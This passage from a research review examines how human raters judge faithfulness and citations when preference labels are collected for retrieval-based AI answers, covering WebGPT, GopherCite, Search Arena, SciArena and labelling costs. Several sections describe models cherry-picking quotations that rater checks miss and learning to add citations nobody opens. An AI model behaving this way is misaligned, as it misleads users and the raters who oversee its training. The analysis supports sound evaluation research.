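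Unsupported inferences seem to cause the most trouble for careful raters. One *FaithBench* article mentions a July 2013 explosion at a chemical plant, and the summary calls it the plant's most recent explosion before the incident in the news. Two of three annotators labelled the sentence questionable. A rater who checks the plant, the explosion and the date one by one will find each of them in the article. The invented court deadline in the landlord example could get past a rater in the same way, since both "Friday" and "court" appear in the post.

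## Training on answers shown with their quotes and references

When a model answers a question from web pages, its source can run to thousands of words, which is too much for raters to read for every pair of answers. Two projects from 2021 and 2022 instead showed raters short quotations chosen by the model being trained. Raters could quickly check an answer against its quotations, but they couldn't see what the model had left out. The models are long obsolete, but the two papers describe their labelling in unusual detail.

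### WebGPT: many checks, one label

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions, nearly all from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model typed commands to search the web, open links, scroll and save quotations. It then wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations alone. Raters saw two answers, each with its quotations as references, and followed these steps:

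1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or should not be answered.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how trustworthy the references were.
4. Mark how well supported each claim was, and how relevant to the question.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of what they said, and on coherence.
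7. Weigh everything up and say which answer was more useful overall.

A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research. For the final choice, Nakano and colleagues suggested considering unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, then extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. But they encouraged raters to use their own judgement, so a rater could still choose an answer with an unsupported claim because it explained more.

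Only the final choice went into training. The team merged "much better" with "better", and counted a tie as half a win for each answer. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other marks, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The detailed checks could therefore affect the model only by changing a rater's final choice. They may have done so, since Hosking and colleagues found that people who mark errors first give them more weight in an overall score. But for most of the project, raters had to complete the earlier steps on only 10% of items. Towards the end, the team made the comparisons on unsupported information and coherence compulsory for every item.

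The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time. New raters preferred its answers to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time, but they did not see the references. They received much shorter instructions and were asked to check doubtful claims with a search engine.

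Neither figure measures whether the sources support the answers. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT's answers contained less invented information than GPT-3's, but they did not test this directly because raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations. WebGPT's remaining false statements were mostly mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information. Earlier studies showed that raters also find such mistakes hard to catch in summaries.

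### GopherCite: a rule that put support first

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind system with 280 billion parameters. It gave a short answer followed by one quotation from a page found through Google. Software restricted the quotation to exact text from the page, so the model could not make up a quotation.

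Raters saw a question and two answers. Each answer appeared in a blue box, with the page title and quotation in a grey box beside it. The screen showed no web addresses. The researchers told raters not to look anything up and warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model.

Raters first decided whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation. They then decided whether it was supported, meaning the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. An answer they knew to be false did not count as supported, even if the quotation backed it, so the second question combined faithfulness with factuality.

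Finally, raters chose the better answer. If only one was both plausible and supported, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could favour the answer that was more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English. They could also declare a tie, and they had to explain their choice in at least seven words.

In the first round of rater screening, Menick and colleagues had 100 people judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. They kept only the 24 who met a threshold of 85% agreement with the researchers on each question. The pool eventually grew to 113 people.

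Unlike WebGPT's detailed marks, these judgements went directly into training. The model first learned to imitate answers that raters had called both plausible and supported. The reward model then learned from 33,242 pairs to predict the rater's choice and, for each answer, whether it would pass both checks. Its loss was the average of the two:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}_{\text{choice}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}_{\text{both checks}}$$

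Menick and colleagues gave the reward model the quotation but not the page it came from, so that the model would score answers from the same evidence as the human raters.

The table shows how often raters judged an answer both plausible and supported. Most figures have a margin of error of 6 to 8 points.

| System | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on approved answers, first attempt | 50.4% | 36.4% |
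| After reinforcement learning, first attempt | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on approved answers, best of 64 by reward score | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (short) or 16 (explanation) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human reference answer and its paragraph | 83.5% | not tested |

Choosing answers by reward score raised the pass rate on short questions by about 30 points, so the reward model had learned to identify answers that raters would approve. In preference comparisons, the best system tied with the human reference answers on short questions (49.5%) and lost to popular Reddit answers on the other questions, with a 42.9% win rate. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers merged each answer and its quotation into a single text and did not ask raters whether the quotation supported the answer.

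Some answers were poor even though their quotes supported them. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, which its quote supported but which doesn't explain why. On questions that needed an explanation, the reinforcement-learning model's share of plausible answers fell as the reward model chose from more candidates.

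### The same answer with different quotations

Menick and colleagues also took 115 short questions and paired the same correct reference answers with different quotations, which shows how much the quotation affects raters' judgements.

| Quotation shown with the correct answer | Judged plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
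| Sentence closest in wording to the question and answer | 51.3% |
| Paragraph chosen by a person | 83.5% |

The answers were the same in every row, so raters must have been reading the quotations. This is some of the best evidence that people use a source when it is short and they have to answer a direct question about it.

A poor excerpt can also make raters reject a correct answer. When asked which town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, has a rugby league team, GopherCite correctly answered Castleford, but its quotation mentioned only the team, so raters marked the answer unsupported. They were following their instructions, and such labels teach a model to choose fuller quotations.

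Raters also accepted answers that the quotation did not fully support. For example, they approved GopherCite's answer that Swiss watches are so sought after because they cover the entire price range. The quotation supports the claim about the price range, but not that this is why people want the watches. Careful annotators in the summarization studies also had trouble with unsupported inferences like this, and shortening the source to two sentences did not prevent the mistake.

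### When the model chooses the evidence

The main objection to this kind of labelling is that a quotation can support a claim that the rest of the page contradicts. Suppose the tenant with the stained carpet asks how long the landlord has to return the rest of the deposit, and the model finds this on an invented city website:

> Landlords must return a deposit within 30 days of the end of a tenancy. If they make deductions, they have 45 days and must send an itemized list.

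The model answers "30 days" and quotes only the first sentence. A rater who sees only the quotation will approve the answer, because the quotation is genuine and matches it. If the rater also sees the second sentence, they will know that the answer is wrong, because this landlord is making a deduction.

In the theory section's model of one comparison, let $h$ be the share of faults that a rater can discover only by reading beyond the quotation. The chance of exposing a fault then falls from $c$ to $c(1-h)$. If $c = 0.6$, raters never over-flag, and they otherwise lean towards the unfaithful answer ($q = 0.35$), they choose the unfaithful answer more than half the time once $h$ exceeds about 0.62. Training could increase $h$, since raters penalize faults that the quotation exposes and miss the others.

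Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure "incentivizes models to cherry-pick references" that raters will find convincing, even if these do not fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, and expected more capable models to make the problem worse. Menick and colleagues also raised this problem, giving the example of a study that seems convincing to readers who don't know that several others failed to replicate it.

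Two features of GopherCite could have encouraged selective quotation. It wrote the answer first and then chose a quotation to support it, rather than basing the answer on the evidence. The researchers also told raters that shorter evidence was better when the two checks favored neither answer, and a shorter quotation leaves out more of the page.

Menick and colleagues partly tested for this problem using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also judged plausible and supported, at least 62% of the answers judged plausible and supported were not truthful.

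When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew this was not literally true. Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quote encourages such answers, because the model is unlikely to find a page saying that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

This test shows that support from a quotation is a poor guide to truth on trick questions, but it doesn't show how often quotations misrepresent their own pages. The Red Bull page, for example, does report the slogan. To measure misrepresentation, researchers would have to show some raters the quotation and others the whole page, and neither paper reports doing this. The closest evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' study, where selective quoting misled raters even with the whole story on screen.

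WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the TruthfulQA questions. Its raters judged how trustworthy the references were, while GopherCite's raters were told to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. But the systems differed in too many other ways to attribute WebGPT's result to its rating procedure.

Both teams suggested adding a second model that looks for evidence against the answer. In the deposit example, it would quote the sentence about 45 days. Raters would have a little more to read, but they would no longer depend on one model's choice of evidence.

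Another option is to show raters the text that the model received instead of a quotation it chose. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes this approach for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow wrote a search query, received a page title and a fragment of the page from Google, and wrote its reply. The interface could show raters this title and fragment as supporting evidence. Sparrow could not leave out an unfavorable sentence from the fragment, but its choice of query still influenced the evidence. The fragment could also omit something important from the rest of the page.

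Some true claims have no short quotation to support them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require a list of every president's occupations to verify. Raters who see only a short quotation would have to mark this claim unsupported, so training would discourage the model from making such claims.

### Asking about support before overall quality

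Suppose two models answer the deposit question, and both quote the full passage:

> Answer A: 45 days from the end of the tenancy.

> Answer B: Your landlord is making a deduction, so he has 45 days from the end of the tenancy. If he misses the deadline, he has to refund the full $900, so it's worth writing down the date you moved out.

Both answers get the deadline right, but the passage doesn't mention a penalty. A rater who first asks which answer is more useful will probably choose B, because it explains the deadline and tells the tenant what to do. A rater who first checks support will pass A and fail B. Under GopherCite's rule, that rater must choose A even if they still find B more useful, so the same two answers get opposite labels. Under WebGPT's instructions, the rater could choose either answer, because support was listed first but was not decisive.

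In the earlier model, a fault always decided the choice once a rater found it. GopherCite's rule makes this true whenever the other answer passes both checks, but the rule also gives more weight to raters' mistakes. If the city website mentions the penalty in a later paragraph that neither answer quotes, B is faithful to the page but is still penalized for its choice of quotation.

Rashkin and colleagues showed raters the source only at a later stage, which separates judgments of support from judgments of clarity rather than of usefulness. They found that hiding the source at first was crucial for getting raters to judge clarity strictly.

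In one task, models replied to chat messages using a sentence from Wikipedia. Raters could understand every reply written by a person, but found only 15.6% of these fully supported by the sentence. They could understand 99.5% of the replies from a model trained to stick to its source, and found 92.4% of these fully supported. The large difference in support, despite nearly equal clarity, doesn't mean that the human replies were worse, because people in conversation naturally add things that aren't in the sentence.

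Short passages also caused disagreement about who or what they described. In one example, the passage referred to "mayer" and the answer referred to John Mayer. Raters accepted this, but the researchers, acting as experts, did not.

Rashkin and colleagues' procedure rates one output at a time, so a team collecting preference labels would have to apply it to both outputs. If only one passed, it would win. Otherwise, the team would still need to ask which was better overall. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) apply criteria in a similar order in ContextualJudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for testing language models as judges. The more faithful answer wins, and completeness matters only when two answers are equally faithful.

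### Who labels retrieved answers now

Some newer datasets use language models instead of human raters. In *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a test for reward models from 1,485 pairs of answers based on retrieved documents. They argued that people would struggle to read so much text and give reliable preferences, so they had four commercial language models score the answers on qualities such as correctness, faithfulness and citation precision. They dropped answers on which the models disagreed.

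The resulting labels had an average correlation of 0.84 with human annotations. The correlation was lowest for questions that required combining several documents (0.74) and for citations (0.78), two categories that depend heavily on comparing the answer with its sources. The human annotations are an uncertain standard, because people labelling these pairs have to work with the same texts whose length led the researchers to use models.

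Jin and colleagues then tested 45 reward models on these pairs. The best model chose the preferred answer 78.3% of the time overall but only 68.1% on citation pairs, where guessing would get half right. A team that trains on such a model's scores could therefore miss many citation errors even if its original labels were good.

The preferred answer in these datasets isn't always the one most faithful to the source. For one part of RAG-RewardBench, the researchers had GPT-4o write documents containing false information, and preferred answers that kept to the truth. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) used no raters. A model answered each question twice, once with retrieved passages and once from memory. The researchers kept the cases in which exactly one answer matched the known correct answer, and labelled the matching answer as preferred. When the passages were misleading and the model's memory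 was right, the preferred answer was the one that ignored the source. Such labels suit a system that should give correct answers whatever it retrieves, but would be wrong for one that has to report what a document says.

People still did the labelling for *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, and *ragR* gives some reason to keep them involved. In that paper, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's ratings of retrieval-based answers with those of two human annotators. The ratings were quality scores, not preference labels. The model generally agreed with the annotators but differed from them more when it had to identify unsupported statements.

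As of October 2026, no leading developer appears to have explained how it collects preference labels for its commercial assistant's retrieval-based answers in as much detail as the WebGPT and GopherCite papers did. Outsiders can't tell whether people or models provide these labels, or whether raters see full passages, quotations chosen by the model, or only the answers.

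## Votes on cited answers when the sources are a click away

GopherCite showed its raters the evidence in a box beside each answer. On two public voting sites, the sources are a click away, and voters choose whether to open them. Together the sites have collected more than 33,000 votes on answers with citations, enough to look for patterns in the answers that win.

### Irrelevant citations on Search Arena

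On the Search Arena website, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes there over seven weeks in spring 2025. Visitors asked their own questions, and only about a fifth wanted a single fact. Others wanted recommendations, analysis or instructions.

To find out what the votes rewarded, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise votes into a ranking. It works like the reward model's pairwise formula, with an extra term for a feature of the answers:

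$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \beta z\big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, and $z$ is the rescaled difference between the answers on some feature, such as the number of citations. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly votes correlate with that feature. For citation count it was 0.209, so if two models are equally strong, an answer that is one rescaled unit ahead on citations should win about 55% of the time.

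Counting citations doesn't show whether they are any good, so the researchers took about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request and downloaded the cited pages. A language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, split each answer into claims and matched each claim with the link cited for it. It then labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Human experts checked some of the labels, but the paper doesn't report how many they found correct.

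Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. By these figures, an answer one unit ahead on supporting citations should win only about 50.5% of the time against an answer one unit ahead on irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Careless voting doesn't explain this pattern, because random votes would push every coefficient towards zero. Three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties. The votes therefore contain information, but very little about whether a citation supports its claim.

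The label "irrelevant" covers different faults, however. If the earlier answer that promised the tenant a full refund when the landlord missed the deadline had cited the city website, which mentions no such penalty, "irrelevant" would not strictly apply, because the labelling instructions reserved it for claims completely irrelevant to the page. But neither of the other labels would fit better. Miroyan and colleagues found that the irrelevant pairs included links to loosely related material as well as claims that departed subtly from the page, which a voter could miss even after opening it.

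Answer length may also explain some of the apparent reward for irrelevant citations. Longer answers won more often (a coefficient of 0.334), and they have room for more claims and more citations of every kind. The paper describes adding the three citation counts to the model but doesn't mention adding length to that analysis.

Voters can also reward good use of sources without seeing any citations. In a separate test on a general chat site, the researchers compared a model with web search, its citations hidden, with the same model without search. The overall vote was close (143 for search, 156 against and 245 ties), but voters favoured the search version on factual lookups. An answer with the right date, for example, may win because the voter knows the date or because an exact date sounds convincing.

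### Researchers voting on scientific answers

Raters in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar choice but knew more about the subject. The paper reports 20,832 votes from 102 researchers, most of them doctoral students. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and received an hour of training. They asked questions about scientific literature and compared two long answers with citations.

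Zhao and colleagues controlled more of what voters saw. Both models received the same 30 retrieved passages, so neither could win by searching better. The researchers also removed headings, bold text and bullet points, which can attract votes regardless of content.

For the citation analysis, the researchers sampled 3,000 votes and had another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compare each citation with what the answer said about it. They merged irrelevant and contradicting citations into one category. The table gives each coefficient for both sites and the win rate it implies for an answer one unit ahead when the models are equally strong.

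| Feature | Search Arena | Implied win rate | SciArena | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% | 0.039 | 51% |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 57% | 0.155 | 54% |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | 57% | −0.154 (with contradicting) | 46% |
| Contradicting citations | not significant | – | merged with irrelevant | – |
| Length | 0.334 | 58% | 0.141 | 54% |

A unit may represent a different number of citations or words on each site, so small differences between the columns mean little. But unsupported citations counted against an answer on SciArena, while irrelevant ones counted in its favour on Search Arena. On SciArena, an answer with one unit more supporting citations and one unit fewer unsupported ones than its rival should win about 58% of the time.

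The researchers' votes were also fairly consistent. When a second expert from a closely related field judged the same pair, the two agreed 82% of the time. Voters who judged a pair again after at least two weeks repeated their choice 94% of the time. Noisy voting is therefore unlikely to explain the preference for accurate citations, though the voters could share a bias.

### Separating citations from everything around them

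In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the SciArena votes with more controls. They kept 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and the voter chose a winner. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, in which 31 annotators who had doctorates or were studying for them compared answers from two models. In both datasets, the judges could access the cited sources.

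They used mixed-effects models, which separate patterns shared across the data from those specific to a group:

$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid \mathbf{u})}{1-P(y=1 \mid \mathbf{u})} = \mathbf{X}\boldsymbol{\beta} + \mathbf{Z}\mathbf{u}$$

The left side is the log odds that the rater picks the first answer ($y=1$). $\mathbf{X}$ contains the differences between the two answers on each feature, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ contains the effects of those features across the whole dataset. $\mathbf{Z}$ records the groups each comparison belongs to, such as the models that wrote the answers or the subject of the question, and $\mathbf{u}$ adjusts the prediction for those groups. For example, if one model writes better answers and also cites more papers, its group adjustment can account for its general advantage, so the estimated effect of citations doesn't include all of it.

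For SciArena, the groups also included question types and pairs of models, and the effect of a feature could vary between groups. The researchers started with a large set of such adjustments and removed those that didn't improve the statistical model enough to justify the added complexity. As a check, they ranked the models by their adjustments, and this ranking correlated at 0.92 with SciArena's own leaderboard. ResearchQA was too small for so many adjustments, so its statistical model had only one, for the scientific field.

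Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured by entropy:

$$C_D = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here, $n$ is the number of different sources, and $p_i$ is the share of the answer's citations that go to source $i$. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper five times and three others once each has twice as many citations, but its diversity is only about 1.55 because most of them point to the same paper.

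The analysis also controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content the other answer lacked. It included the age of the cited papers on SciArena, and mismatches between citation numbers in the text and the reference list on ResearchQA, such as a "[7]" with no seventh reference. The table shows the change in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when the difference between the answers on one feature rose by one standard deviation.

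| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversity | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
| Number of citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Age of cited papers | +0.7 (−0.3 to 1.7) | not measured |
| Mismatched references | not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content the other answer lacked | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |

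The negative effect of citation count seems to conflict with SciArena's small positive coefficient, although both come from the same votes. A likely reason is that the negative estimate controls for citation diversity. Answers with more citations usually cite more distinct papers, and a simple count reflects both. Among answers with the same diversity, extra citations are mostly repeats of papers already cited. Raters may have disliked this repetition rather than well-referenced answers.

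The SciArena effects are small. If two answers would otherwise each win half the time, a one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raises the leading answer's chance of winning to about 52%. The ResearchQA effects are larger but much less certain, because they come from 169 comparisons between the same two models. The interval for citation count nearly reaches zero.

Hou and colleagues emphasize that these are correlations. Nobody changed only the citations in an answer and asked people to choose again. An answer with more diverse citations might also cover the field better in ways that length and word-based measures of content don't capture.

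### Preferences that don't require opening a source

Voters' access to the sources doesn't show that they read them. The researchers asked four language models to judge the same pairs of answers without access to the cited papers. On SciArena, one standard deviation more citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points when the language models judged, compared with 1.8 points when people did. A preference for diverse citations can therefore arise from the answer alone, so finding it in human votes isn't evidence that the voters checked the sources.

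The penalty for mismatched references has the same limitation. Raters who marked an answer down for a missing seventh reference had read it carefully, since none of the four language models showed a significant penalty. But raters could find the fault by looking at the end of the answer, without knowing what any paper said.

Hou and colleagues also altered the reference lists on ResearchQA and left the answers unchanged. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the language models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose the answer with the altered list. Swapping the web addresses so that titles linked to the wrong papers made them only 2.0 to 4.0 points less likely to choose it. Judges that can't open links react mainly to whether the list looks right. The researchers didn't repeat this test with people, who could have opened the links and noticed the swapped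 addresses.

The supporting-citation result from Zhao and colleagues is better evidence that voters paid attention to sources, because it depends on what the cited text says. But a researcher may have recognized a false claim about a familiar paper without opening it. Neither that study nor Hou and colleagues' analysis reports how often voters followed a citation.

### Why the two sites differ

Expertise is the most obvious explanation. A chemist may notice a wrong claim about a well-known paper from memory, while a visitor asking which laptop to buy may know nothing about the pages cited. In the earlier model of one comparison, expertise raises $c$, the chance of exposing a fault, even when the rater doesn't open the source. Experts' advantage should shrink when the cited paper is new or outside their specialty.

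The task also differs. References are part of what the reader wants from a scientific answer, because a researcher may read or cite them. Someone who wants instructions for installing a program may care only whether the instructions work. Search Arena's results fit this explanation, since the effect of citation count was largest on requests for analysis and not significant on requests for practical guidance.

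On Search Arena, a long list of citations may also be a sign of a better search, because each model found its own pages. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its comparisons when set to gather more search results and 57.6% on the default setting. It also cited more sources when it gathered more results, so voters who preferred those answers could have been responding to better information rather than to the citations. On SciArena, both models started from the same passages, so a higher citation count is a weaker sign of a better search. That difference alone could explain much of the gap between 0.209 and 0.039.

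Training and presentation may have mattered too. The researchers who voted on SciArena had an hour of training and saw plain text, while Search Arena's visitors could vote immediately. But inline citation style had no significant effect on Search Arena votes, so the change from numbered links to author-year citations probably isn't the main cause.

The two analyses also measured support differently. Search Arena compared single claims with whole web pages. SciArena compared what an answer said about a paper with the text retrieved from that paper, and grouped contradictions with irrelevant citations. If contradictions lowered SciArena's combined figure of −0.154, its voters might tolerate irrelevant citations more than that figure suggests.

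Differences in search and in statistical controls can account for much of the disagreement over citation count. They explain the opposite signs on unsupported citations less convincingly, and the voters' knowledge and training seem more likely to matter there. A study could separate these causes by giving the same answers to trained researchers and ordinary visitors, with and without instructions to check the citations, and recording which links each person opened.

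### How often people open citations

In an earlier audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people examine answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. People tended to rate the systems with more accurate citations as less useful.

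Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and these products are now old. But the explanation Liu and colleagues suggest would also apply to newer systems. A system that copies or closely paraphrases a page will cite it accurately, but its answer may read less well and fit the question less closely than an answer that departs from the page. OpenAI's summarizer was also faithful because it copied, although its raters liked the copying.

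Usage data suggest that links prompt few people to read the sources. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Voters comparing two answers have more reason to check the sources than people searching for a quick answer, so their rate could be much higher.

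Citations can raise trust in an answer even when they are unreliable. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a question-answering system that showed no citations, one or five, and sometimes used random ones. Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with a sample representative of the American population, in which links raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

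In the first experiment, participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad citations, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to do so. An experiment that randomly told some people to open the links would show more clearly whether checking lowers trust.

### What source-reachable votes can replace

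Votes on cited answers are a reasonable measure of which answers people like in ordinary use of a search product. Most users won't read the sources, so a voter who doesn't open them is a realistic stand-in for a user. But such a voter can accept errors that a user would want to know about, which is a problem when the votes are used to measure faithfulness.

How far these votes fall short of source-visible labels depends on how many voters open the right source. Suppose voters who read it expose 60% of faults and those who don't expose none. If a share $v$ of voters read it, the average chance of exposing a fault is $0.6v$. Under the earlier assumption that raters otherwise choose the faithful answer 35% of the time, and with no over-flagging, the votes favour the faithful answer only if $v$ is above about 0.38. If one voter in ten reads the source, the faithful answer wins 39% of the time,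 only slightly more than the 35% expected when the source is hidden.

Even this may be too optimistic, because voters don't choose at random which answers to check. If they open links mainly when something sounds wrong, they will be least likely to check a fluent answer with a tidy list of references. A model trained on the votes could learn to add citations that nobody opens, and based on Search Arena's figures, irrelevant citations would help it almost as much as good ones.

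Trained researchers voting within their own fields are a better substitute, since their votes did distinguish supported citations from unsupported ones. A team that can't recruit them could keep the links for most votes and require raters to read the relevant passages for a random sample. Any difference between the two sets of votes would show how much the ordinary votes were missing. For collecting preferences, Hou and colleagues recommend giving raters clear instructions on judging citations, or tools that show them key passages from the sources.

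## Reading time, fatigue and ways to reduce them

Raters who have to read the sources take longer over every label, unlike visitors to a voting site, who can skip them. The added time depends mainly on the length of the source and how many labels the team collects from each reading.

### What reading adds to the cost of a label

Marc Brysbaert's *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019), a review of 190 studies, estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. At 240 words a minute, a 500-word post takes about 2 minutes, a 10,000-word report 42 minutes and a 100,000-word novel 7 hours.

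Suppose a rater reads a source in $R$ minutes, then makes $m$ comparisons between outputs for it, each taking $t$ minutes. The time per label is

$$\text{minutes per label} = \frac{R}{m} + t$$

The table uses an illustrative $t$ of 3 minutes.

| Source | Reading time | Minutes per label, $m=1$ | Minutes per label, $m=6$ | Labels in 100 hours, $m=1$ | Labels in 100 hours, $m=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
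| 500-word post | 2 min | 5 | 3.3 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| 10,000-word report | 42 min | 45 | 10 | 133 | 600 |
| 100,000-word novel | 7 hours | 420 | 73 | 14 | 83 |

With the source hidden, $R$ is zero and raters can produce 2,000 labels in the same 100 hours. A team therefore loses between a tenth and two fifths of those labels by showing raters a short post, and nearly all of them by showing a novel.

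*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) includes timings that can be used to check the formula. Raters at OpenAI took about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage from a book and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, for which the formula gives 2.3 minutes per label. The raters needed only 1.8 minutes, perhaps because they were usually comparing every pair in a set of three summaries, and so had fewer summaries to read than three separate pairs would require.

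Having a rater compare three summaries of the same document in pairs saves reading time, but the three labels partly overlap. A rater who prefers the first summary to the second and the second to the third will almost certainly prefer the first to the third, so the last comparison adds little. Three summaries have only six possible orders, so the three labels carry at most $\log_2 6$, or 2.58, bits of information instead of 3. Ziegler and colleagues also used one reading to judge several summaries, by asking raters to pick the best of four.

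A rater who misunderstands a report will also judge all six pairs by the same misunderstanding, so labels from one reading are not independent. Survey statisticians allow for this by treating $m$ answers with correlation $\rho$ as equivalent to $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.2, another illustrative figure, six labels are equivalent to three independent ones, and each independent label on the 10,000-word report takes 20 minutes rather than 10. That is still less than half of the 45 minutes for a single comparison. Beyond seven or eight comparisons, the time per independent label starts to rise. For the 500-word post, it is lowest at two comparisons.

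The formula also keeps $t$ fixed, which is optimistic for long sources. A rater can't remember every detail of a 10,000-word report, so they have to search it again whenever a statement looks doubtful.

### Time and pay in practice

Few projects publish timings, and most of those that do asked raters to judge single outputs. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of judging the faithfulness of long summaries. *Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) timed people checking summaries of interviews and meetings. *MEMERAG* (Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues, 2025) collected judgements of answers based on retrieved Wikipedia passages, in five languages.

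| Project | Source | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Book passage, about 450 words | Compare two summaries | 2.5 min reading, 1.5 min per comparison |
| Cruz Blandón and colleagues | Five passages, about 610 words in all | Judge every sentence of a short answer | 5.5 min |
| Ernst and colleagues | Transcript, about 950 words | Judge one summary sentence | 108 seconds |
| Krishna and colleagues | Biomedical article, about 3,100 words | Rate three summaries | 35 min (suggested, not measured) |
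| Wu and colleagues | Whole book | Read it | Over 12 hours |

Only the first row describes preference labels. The 12 hours are well above the 7 in the illustration. At 240 words a minute, a rater would read about 173,000 words in 12 hours, so the books were long, the raters read more slowly than Brysbaert's average, or both.

For the biomedical articles, Krishna and colleagues suggested 15 minutes of reading, 5 minutes on each summary and 5 minutes at the end to make the three ratings consistent. They paid $20 an hour, so each article cost about $11.70 per rater, or $3.90 per summary, and three people rated every summary. Legal work can cost far more. In *CUAD*, a collection of contracts with clauses marked by experts, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) estimated 5 to 10 minutes per page at $500 an hour, or about $42 to $83 to read one page once.

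Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% did not use human evaluation. Twenty papers described such evaluation as slow, difficult or expensive. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, also cites the cost of human labelling as a barrier to building such tests.

Hiring cheaper raters is a poor way to offset the cost of reading time. Krishna and colleagues screened applicants by having them judge whether a story supported a marked part of its summary. Experienced workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk got 62% right, when guessing would give about 50%. Freelancers with professional writing experience got about 90%.

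Commercial raters often have time limits. Bloomberg (2023), in *Google's AI Chatbot Is Trained by Humans Who Say They're Overworked, Underpaid and Frustrated*, reported that contractors auditing the chatbot's answers had deadlines as short as three minutes. An average reader can read about 720 words in that time, including both the answers and any source. The Guardian (2025), in *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, described a rater whose limit for reading and fact-checking responses of about 500 words each had dropped from 30 minutes to 15. These are workers' accounts of particular jobs, so they don't establish what is normal across the industry.

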